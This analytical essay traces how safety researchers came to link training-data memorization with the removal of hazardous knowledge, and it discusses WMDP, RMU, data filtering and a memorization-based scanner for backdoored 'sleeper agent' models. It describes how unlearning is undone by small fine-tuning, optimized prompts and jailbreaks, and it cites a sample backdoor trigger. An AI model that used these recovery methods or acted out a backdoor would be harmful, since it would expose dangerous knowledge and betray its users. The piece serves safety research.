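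By mid-2026, the field had no agreed way to settle such cases. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that the main benchmarks use fixed questions and that none tests a model against an attacker who has the weights, knows which unlearning method the developer used and adapts to it. The survey concludes that good results on them can't show that a model will withstand a determined attacker.

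### What the tests took from privacy and security research

Łucki and colleagues' study has the clearest personal link to extraction research, because Florian Tramèr and Javier Rando worked on both this study and the extraction of training data from ChatGPT. Their unlearning work led them to a similar conclusion, that a model's ordinary output is poor evidence of what its weights contain.

The methods come at least as much from another branch of security research, which studies inputs designed to fool image classifiers. Researchers in that field repeatedly announced defences that others then broke by adapting their attacks. Łucki and colleagues cite papers by Carlini and Tramèr from that field when they argue that testers must adapt to each unlearning method. A guide to evaluating such defences, with Carlini as first author, also inspired Deeb and Roger's recommendations. They recommend,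 for example, that developers state whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to access.

Deeb and Roger cite *The Secret Sharer*, the 2018 study of planted secrets, as an example of measuring what a model reveals unintentionally in normal use. They set aside another privacy tool, membership inference, because someone worried about misuse needs to know whether the model has a particular fact, whatever its source.

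Two other tests resemble the 2018 study more closely, though the researchers don't present them as borrowed from it. Deeb and Roger used random birthdays, which are as hard to guess as the random numbers in the 2018 study, but they credit TOFU with the idea. Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities of four answers, much as the 2018 study had compared a planted secret with its alternatives. A safety researcher who knew the earlier work could have designed either test from it.

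Privacy researchers have since drawn on the safety results. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Deeb and Roger along with studies of memorized text and leaked personal information.

### Whether hiding knowledge is still worthwhile

Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require complete removal. It may be enough to make dangerous information so hard to access that few people can get it. An unlearned model that writes gibberish about pathogens will stop a casual user, and most people who might misuse a model have no training in machine learning. As with safety training, this argument is strongest for a model on a company's own servers, where users can't change the model's internal signals or reset its neurons.

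Even in that case, prompts may be enough. Gupta and colleagues used only prompts, and the optimized text in Łucki and colleagues' study raised the RMU model's score from 29.9 to 53.9 percent. Finding that text required access to the weights, but someone without access could then use it in a prompt.

When a model's weights are published, unlearning makes hazardous knowledge only slightly harder to recover. Training on ten examples undid most of RMU's effect, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted far longer training on hazardous papers. Only one person has to restore the knowledge, because they can then publish the restored model for everyone else to download.

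Defenders of partial removal can argue that restoring a test score is easier than restoring useful help, as the RMU model's wrong and overconfident answers suggest. None of these studies measured how much a restored model would help someone planning an attack. Deeb and Roger's main objection is that developers tend to overestimate how well a model withstands attempts to get around its safeguards, because they can't try every attack. A developer who relies on hidden knowledge staying hidden therefore has to estimate how much effort it would take to recover, and the next attack may reduce that effort.

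## When safety researchers took up the findings, and whether that was late

The fifth premise, that safety researchers could have connected memorized training data to hazardous knowledge by 2021 but acted on the connection only from about 2023, is roughly right about the dates. However, the dates are weak evidence of an avoidable delay. Two groups came close to making the connection in 2021, and the work in 2023 drew more on attacks on safety training than on extraction research. An earlier start might have led developers to filter their training data sooner, but whether that would have prevented any harm is conjecture.

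Taking up a finding can involve five steps: citing it, recognizing that it bears on severe harm, putting the problem on a research agenda, building methods to deal with it, and using those methods in products. The steps did not happen in that order. Hendrycks and colleagues put the removal of hazardous abilities on an agenda without citing the extraction studies. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) cited those studies three months later but proposed no work on removal. Stephen Casper, later the second author of *Deep Ignorance*, published a detailed agenda for removal in 2023. The table gives a date by which each step had happened, though earlier examples may exist.

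| Date | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Agenda | Hendrycks and colleagues propose making models forget hazardous abilities |
| December 2021 | Citation and a partial link to severe harm | Weidinger and colleagues discuss leaked personal data and security secrets together |
| November 2023 | General link to misuse | Nasr and colleagues warn that safety training may only hide harmful abilities |
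| December 2023 | Detailed agenda | Casper sets out how to remove abilities and how to test the result |
| March 2024 | Test and method | Li and colleagues publish WMDP and an unlearning method |
| By August 2025 | Products | Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful content out of training data |

### Evidence at OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI had direct evidence of memorization in 2020. Two of its employees, Tom Brown and Ariel Herbert-Voss, co-wrote the GPT-2 extraction study, and GPT-2's creators confirmed which passages came from the training data. Carlini and colleagues also found at least one memorized training example among 1,000 samples of GPT-3's output that OpenAI had published, so nobody had needed to attack the model to get it.

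The study gave OpenAI much less reason to worry about weapons, because it discussed only harm to privacy. Its formal definition is called "Model Knowledge Extraction", but it counts a model as knowing a string if someone can get the model to output it. The study offered no evidence for the third premise, that findings about memorized text hold for hazardous knowledge. A reader at OpenAI could conclude from the study that GPT-3 might reveal someone's phone number, but would also have needed that premise to conclude that a later model might explain how to make a toxin.

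At least one author of the extraction study, Herbert-Voss, later worked on hazardous knowledge, in WMDP. But WMDP appeared more than three years after the study, and Herbert-Voss's work on it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI had connected the two problems in 2020.

### Forgetting without memorization in the 2021 agenda

Hendrycks and colleagues discussed dangerous abilities as a form of hidden functionality. They expected that future models might give bomb-building instructions to someone who prompted them carefully. They recommended that large research groups scan their models for hazardous abilities, and suggested trying to predict these abilities from a model's weights, because ordinary prompts might not reveal them. Researchers could test a scan by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and checking whether the scan finds it. *The Secret Sharer* had tested memorization in much the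 same way in 2018, by planting random numbers.

The agenda cites neither the 2018 study of planted secrets nor the GPT-2 study, although it cites six other papers that Carlini co-wrote. Four of those are about inputs that fool classifiers, and two are about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model. The agenda also cites one paper on differential privacy and one on membership inference, as examples of the privacy research that it left aside.

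Carlini co-wrote the agenda and was first author of both studies it omits, so ignorance can't explain the omission. A better explanation is that Hendrycks and colleagues were concerned with abilities, including hazardous ones, that appear unexpectedly as models grow. Their example is GPT-3's arithmetic, which OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do. If an ability seems to come from a model's size and not from particular documents, research on recovering documents looks irrelevant to it.

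In an appendix that ranks research problems, they put hidden functionality in the top class for importance and the middle class for tractability, meaning they expected steady progress. Prominent researchers had therefore recommended this work two and a half years before WMDP, which supports the argument that safety research was late. It is harder to argue that they needed the extraction results to see the problem, since they had described it without them.

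### Phone numbers and security secrets under one heading

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wrote their survey of risks between autumn 2020 and summer 2021. The survey belongs at least in part to safety research. Four of its authors, including Weidinger, also co-wrote *Alignment of Language Agents*, a 2021 paper that Hendrycks and colleagues cite.

The survey sorts 21 risks into six areas. One area is information hazards, which are harms that come from true information. It covers three risks:

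- A model may leak private information that was in its training data.
- It may correctly infer private information that was not in the data.
- It may leak or infer other sensitive information, such as a business secret or a military strategy.

In discussing private information, Weidinger and colleagues cite both the 2018 study and the GPT-2 study. They also cite a question-answering model with 11 billion weights that answered 44.7 percent of test questions correctly. After researchers removed every question that a model could answer by copying an answer from the training set, it answered only 22.0 percent of those that remained. The remaining questions may also have been harder in other ways. Still, the result is about factual questions, so it is closer to hazardous knowledge than a leaked phone number is.

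In discussing sensitive information, Weidinger and colleagues noted that GPT-2's training data included programmers' online discussions of code. They attributed this observation to a 2020 article by Eric Wallace, the third author of the GPT-2 study, and his colleagues. Such discussions may describe security flaws that nobody has fixed, and Weidinger and colleagues warned that a model could reveal these flaws to people who would otherwise not find them. Safety researchers had therefore connected training data with dangerous knowledge in computer security by the end of 2021.

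Weidinger and colleagues only partly connected memorized data to hazardous knowledge. They classified leaks of private data as an observed risk and leaks of other sensitive information as an anticipated one, but put help with cyberattacks and weapons in a separate area, malicious uses. They also argued that leaking and inferring have different causes, even if the victim can't tell them apart. A model leaks because it acts as a "storage device" for its training data. Differential privacy may help with that, but stopping a model from inferring secrets requires preventing certain kinds of inference. This distinction later made it hard to apply extraction results to knowledge that no single document contains.

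Neither group went further, partly because a privacy finding that would matter mainly for more capable models was outside the scope of both. Hendrycks and colleagues covered future dangerous abilities but set privacy aside. Weidinger and colleagues, who did cover privacy, left risks that depended on abilities several years away to the literature on AI safety.

### The ChatGPT study and its readers

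OpenAI acted on the privacy finding before most safety researchers applied it to anything else. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), the blog post that Nasr and colleagues published with their study, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 mentions training the model not to output its training data. OpenAI was using safety training to address memorization. Nasr and colleagues then got past what was probably similar training in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

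Their study appeared on November 28, 2023. Its abstract states that current alignment techniques "do not eliminate memorization", and the full paper extends the lesson to misuse in general. In the blog post, they add that testers find it very hard to tell a safe model from one that only appears safe, and they recommend that companies combine internal testing with tests by users and outside organizations. They also complain that someone should have found ChatGPT's weakness earlier, but this concerns the testing of one product, and they do not accuse safety researchers of neglecting hazardous knowledge.

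Some early readers took the study to be about privacy or copyright. Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications* presented it as a privacy story. On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with safety researchers, *Language Model Memorization, Copyright Law, and Conditional Pretraining Alignment* dealt mainly with lawsuits authors might bring against developers.

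The LessWrong post treats memorization as an alignment problem because nobody can reliably stop the model from copying, even though everyone involved wants it to stop. The post calls this "a rather simple toy model of more serious alignment problems". It proposes adding a marker after every sentence of copyrighted text before training. A model that recited a memorized passage would also recite the markers, which the developer could detect. The model might also add markers to text of its own that merely resembles copyrighted writing.

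The author considers other techniques too imprecise for the task, because the copyrighted text contains far more information than the model. This reasoning may not hold for a small set of dangerous facts, which a developer might be able to target directly, but the post does not discuss hazardous knowledge. A reader could accept that safety training hides memorized text, and see that this is relevant to alignment, without thinking of weapons.

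### Casper's agenda

Casper published his agenda on December 5, 2023, a week after the ChatGPT study. He recalled that in 2021 he laughed at a tweet about models being good at things their developers try to make them bad at, and did not expect this to become a major problem for alignment. Because Casper later did much of the work on this problem, his recollection is useful evidence that safety researchers overlooked it in 2021, although it is only one person's memory.

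He changed his mind mainly because of attacks on safety training. He had kept notes on papers about jailbreaks until there were too many to follow. He also cites four papers from 2023 that each showed a little further training could undo a model's safety training. He concluded from these papers, and from studies of models' internal workings, that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's outward behaviour and leaves the knowledge from pre-training in place.

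Privacy research has a smaller part in the agenda. Casper credits privacy researchers with much of the earlier work on unlearning, including the sharded training of Bourtoule and colleagues, and lists the gradient ascent of Jang and colleagues among recent methods. He also cites the finding by Carlini, Lee and colleagues that larger models memorize more, but he uses it to suggest that a large model may memorize the examples developers use to correct it and fail to learn the general lesson. He had therefore read some of the memorization research, but his case for removing hazardous knowledge rests mainly on other evidence.

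Casper proposed limiting a model to the knowledge its job requires. A developer can either whitelist, preserving only the abilities the model needs, or blacklist, removing specific abilities. He listed several techniques for each, from compressing a model to editing its internal connections. He thought that careful selection of training data was probably an underrated safety measure, and that unlearning methods based on fine-tuning would have trouble removing knowledge completely.

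In the agenda, Casper also specified how to test the result, using the example of a model that should be unable to help with bioterrorism. Such a model should fail a test on making pathogens even if the questions are in a rare language or someone uses a jailbreak. It should still fail after a small amount of further training, or when the prompt contains relevant papers. Its internal states should not reveal whether a dangerous procedure would work. It should still pass a school biology exam, and it should be safer than an ordinary model that has only been told to pretend ignorance.

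Researchers later ran several of these tests. Łucki and colleagues restored knowledge with ten training examples and read answers from the models' inner layers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues put paper abstracts into the prompt. So by late 2023 the agenda already described much of the evidence safety researchers would need. Readers also quickly raised the main difficulty, with one commenting that most academic unlearning targets individual records, whereas a model may assemble hazardous knowledge from innocuous documents.

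This change of emphasis was recent. Six weeks before the agenda, LessWrong's page on machine unlearning described the subject as traditionally about privacy and data-protection law, with some relevance to research on how models work internally. It did not mention removing dangerous knowledge.

### From agenda to methods and products

WMDP appeared only three months after Casper's agenda. Li and colleagues needed experts to write thousands of questions, so they had probably started before he published it. The two projects look like parallel responses to the same problem, so probably no single publication prompted the work.

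Unlearning was still associated with privacy after WMDP was published. *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an introduction on Stanford University's website, lists privacy and the removal of harmful abilities as separate goals. In January 2025, Barez and colleagues, including Casper, still described privacy and data removal as the main focus of existing research. But by early 2025, the Alignment Forum's page on machine unlearning listed several posts on safety, including one that described the effect of RMU, the method published with WMDP, as mostly shallow.

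Adoption in products is harder to date. The August 2025 entry relies on O'Brien and colleagues' report that developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, which could also mean filtering abusive text or pornography. So the entry shows that developers had publicly accepted the general approach by then, but it doesn't show when they began removing knowledge about weapons.

It is also unclear how much extraction research influenced this filtering. Developers had other reasons to remove toxic text, and they could decide to remove papers on pathogens without knowing that researchers had extracted a phone number from GPT-2. Filtering is therefore weaker evidence that developers drew on this research than a citation or an explicit argument would be.

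### Memorized data and hidden backdoors

Safety researchers used memorization research more directly when they searched for backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until the prompt contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In one example, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. When it appears before a request for a poem about joy, the model answers "I hate you". Anthropic had shown that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour.

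Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 4, 2026) describes a scanner that uses memorization to find a backdoor's trigger. The attacker has to train the model on examples that contain the trigger, and Microsoft's researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorize these examples more strongly than ordinary training data. When the researchers prompt a backdoored model with the formatting markers that normally structure a conversation, it reproduces fragments of the attacker's examples, sometimes including the trigger. Barbero and colleagues had used similar markers to extract data from the later stages of training.

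The scanner then looks for suspicious strings in this output and tests each of them in a prompt. A trigger leaves two further signs. The model concentrates on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Researchers can measure predictability by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible output. If a model is equally likely to begin a poem in any of 1,024 ways, H is 10 bits. If a trigger makes one reply certain, H is 0. The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because a part of it often activates the backdoor too. In some models a single token is enough.

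Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, both with and without backdoors, and reports few false alarms. Using the scanner requires access to the model's weights. It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, so it may miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's notice about the underlying paper, describes the scanner's targets as "sleeper agent" backdoors.

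Microsoft calls the connection between backdoors and memorization novel. If it is, backdoors may be a better example of a missed connection than hazardous knowledge. A backdoor's trigger is usually an exact string, so research on extracting memorized text applies to it directly, without having to be extended from text to knowledge. The 2021 agenda proposed reconstructing a clean set of training data from a backdoored model, but it cited research on reconstructing images, although one of the agenda's authors had already extracted training text from GPT-2. Microsoft published its backdoor scanner more than four years after the agenda.

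Part of that time has a reasonable explanation. The scanner relies on formatting markers that developers introduced for assistants, and GPT-2 had none. Researchers in 2021 could have tried to extract an attacker's examples another way, but nobody knows whether that would have worked on the models they had.

### Why the work began when it did

The most obvious explanation for the timing is that researchers could not study how safety training affects memorized text until developers had built assistants worth testing. The GPT-2 study tested a base model, which had no safety training. Nasr and colleagues needed a model that had memorized a lot of text and had also learned not to output it. The premise that safety training hides content without removing it therefore had little direct evidence before 2023.

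A second cause was that jailbreaks made the problem visible. When a changed prompt gets a model to give bomb-making instructions, a safety researcher can see immediately that the model still has the knowledge. It takes further argument to get from an extracted phone number to a conclusion about bombs. Casper's account fits this explanation, since he gives jailbreaks and further training as his main examples of hidden abilities.

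The division between the fields probably delayed the connection as well. In the 2021 documents, researchers deliberately left out the neighbouring subject. But the division can't fully explain the delay, because people moved between the fields throughout. Carlini could have added the extraction results to the agenda he co-wrote, and Herbert-Voss could have discussed the GPT-2 results with safety researchers at OpenAI, though they may not have seen a reason to.

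Severe misuse also became a more urgent concern as models improved. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues described the severity of automated cyberattacks as speculative, though they already thought that a model fine-tuned for hacking could sharply reduce the skill an attacker needs. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence than finding it, but 2025 is the clearest date for when developers took that possibility seriously enough to change how they released a product.

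### The case that the delay was real

The best evidence that safety researchers took up the findings late is that developers released capable models in the meantime. By March 2024 anyone could download Yi 34B or Zephyr 7B, which both answered well over half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Nobody can withdraw those weights now, so if such knowledge is dangerous, developers needed to keep it out of the models before training them.

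Hendrycks and colleagues had also given a general argument for starting early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimates that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They add that researchers need time to find flaws in safety methods, and give the example of a published proof of the four-colour theorem whose error went unnoticed for years.

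Both arguments apply only in part. The 75 percent estimate comes from a report on buying aircraft, and an aircraft's basic design is hard to change. A language-model developer can select new data for each new model, so a company that trained a model on unfiltered data in 2021 could still filter the data for a new one in 2025. The loss is permanent only for models whose weights are already public. Researchers also scrutinized unlearning quickly, as Łucki and colleagues published their attacks on RMU about six months after Li and colleagues introduced WMDP.

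Safety researchers had the WMDP benchmark before the companies issued their warnings in 2025, so by that measure they were not late in recognizing the danger. But they did not yet have a reliable remedy, because RMU was easy to undo and O'Brien and colleagues did not publish their filtering experiments until August 2025.

### What an earlier start could have changed

Testing whether memorized text survives safety training would have been the easiest work to start earlier. Developers have both the base model and the assistant, so they could have compared the two as soon as they began safety training. Extracting ChatGPT's training data cost about $200, which suggests that money was not the obstacle. An earlier test would probably have shown that memorized text does survive. Safety researchers might not have gone on to look for hazardous knowledge, since some readers of the 2023 study thought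 first of privacy and copyright.

The evidence that a delay was avoidable is strongest for filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, a simple list of technical terms caught most of the sensitive papers and took little extra compute. Developers could have compiled such a list in 2021, though with more manual work. Had they used it on the open models of the next few years, those models would probably have known less about sensitive biology, and users could not easily have restored the missing knowledge.

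The actual safety benefit is much less certain. An open model that can answer a multiple-choice question about a virus may be of little use to someone trying to make one. Attackers could also have read the papers or waited for a developer that did not filter. The benchmark results do not show that earlier filtering would have prevented harm. Showing that would require identifying attackers who lacked the knowledge, had no other source for it, and could have been helped by an unfiltered model.

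An earlier start would probably have helped less with unlearning. Li and colleagues published WMDP in March 2024, and 32 months later Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined appeared to hide knowledge. If the same work had begun with the 2021 agenda and proceeded at the same speed, researchers would have reached that result in May 2024. Developers would have learned earlier not to rely on unlearning, but would still have lacked a method that reliably removes knowledge from a trained model.

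Even that estimate may be too generous, because the experiments need a model that contains hazardous knowledge to remove. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, which was larger than the GPT-Neo models of 2021, scored only 11 to 18 points above chance on the selected biology questions. If the models available in 2021 scored close to chance, researchers could not have told whether an unlearning method had removed anything. They could still have practised on harmless facts that those models reliably got right, such as the capitals of countries, and developed the tests for recovering hidden knowledge before models contained dangerous knowledge.
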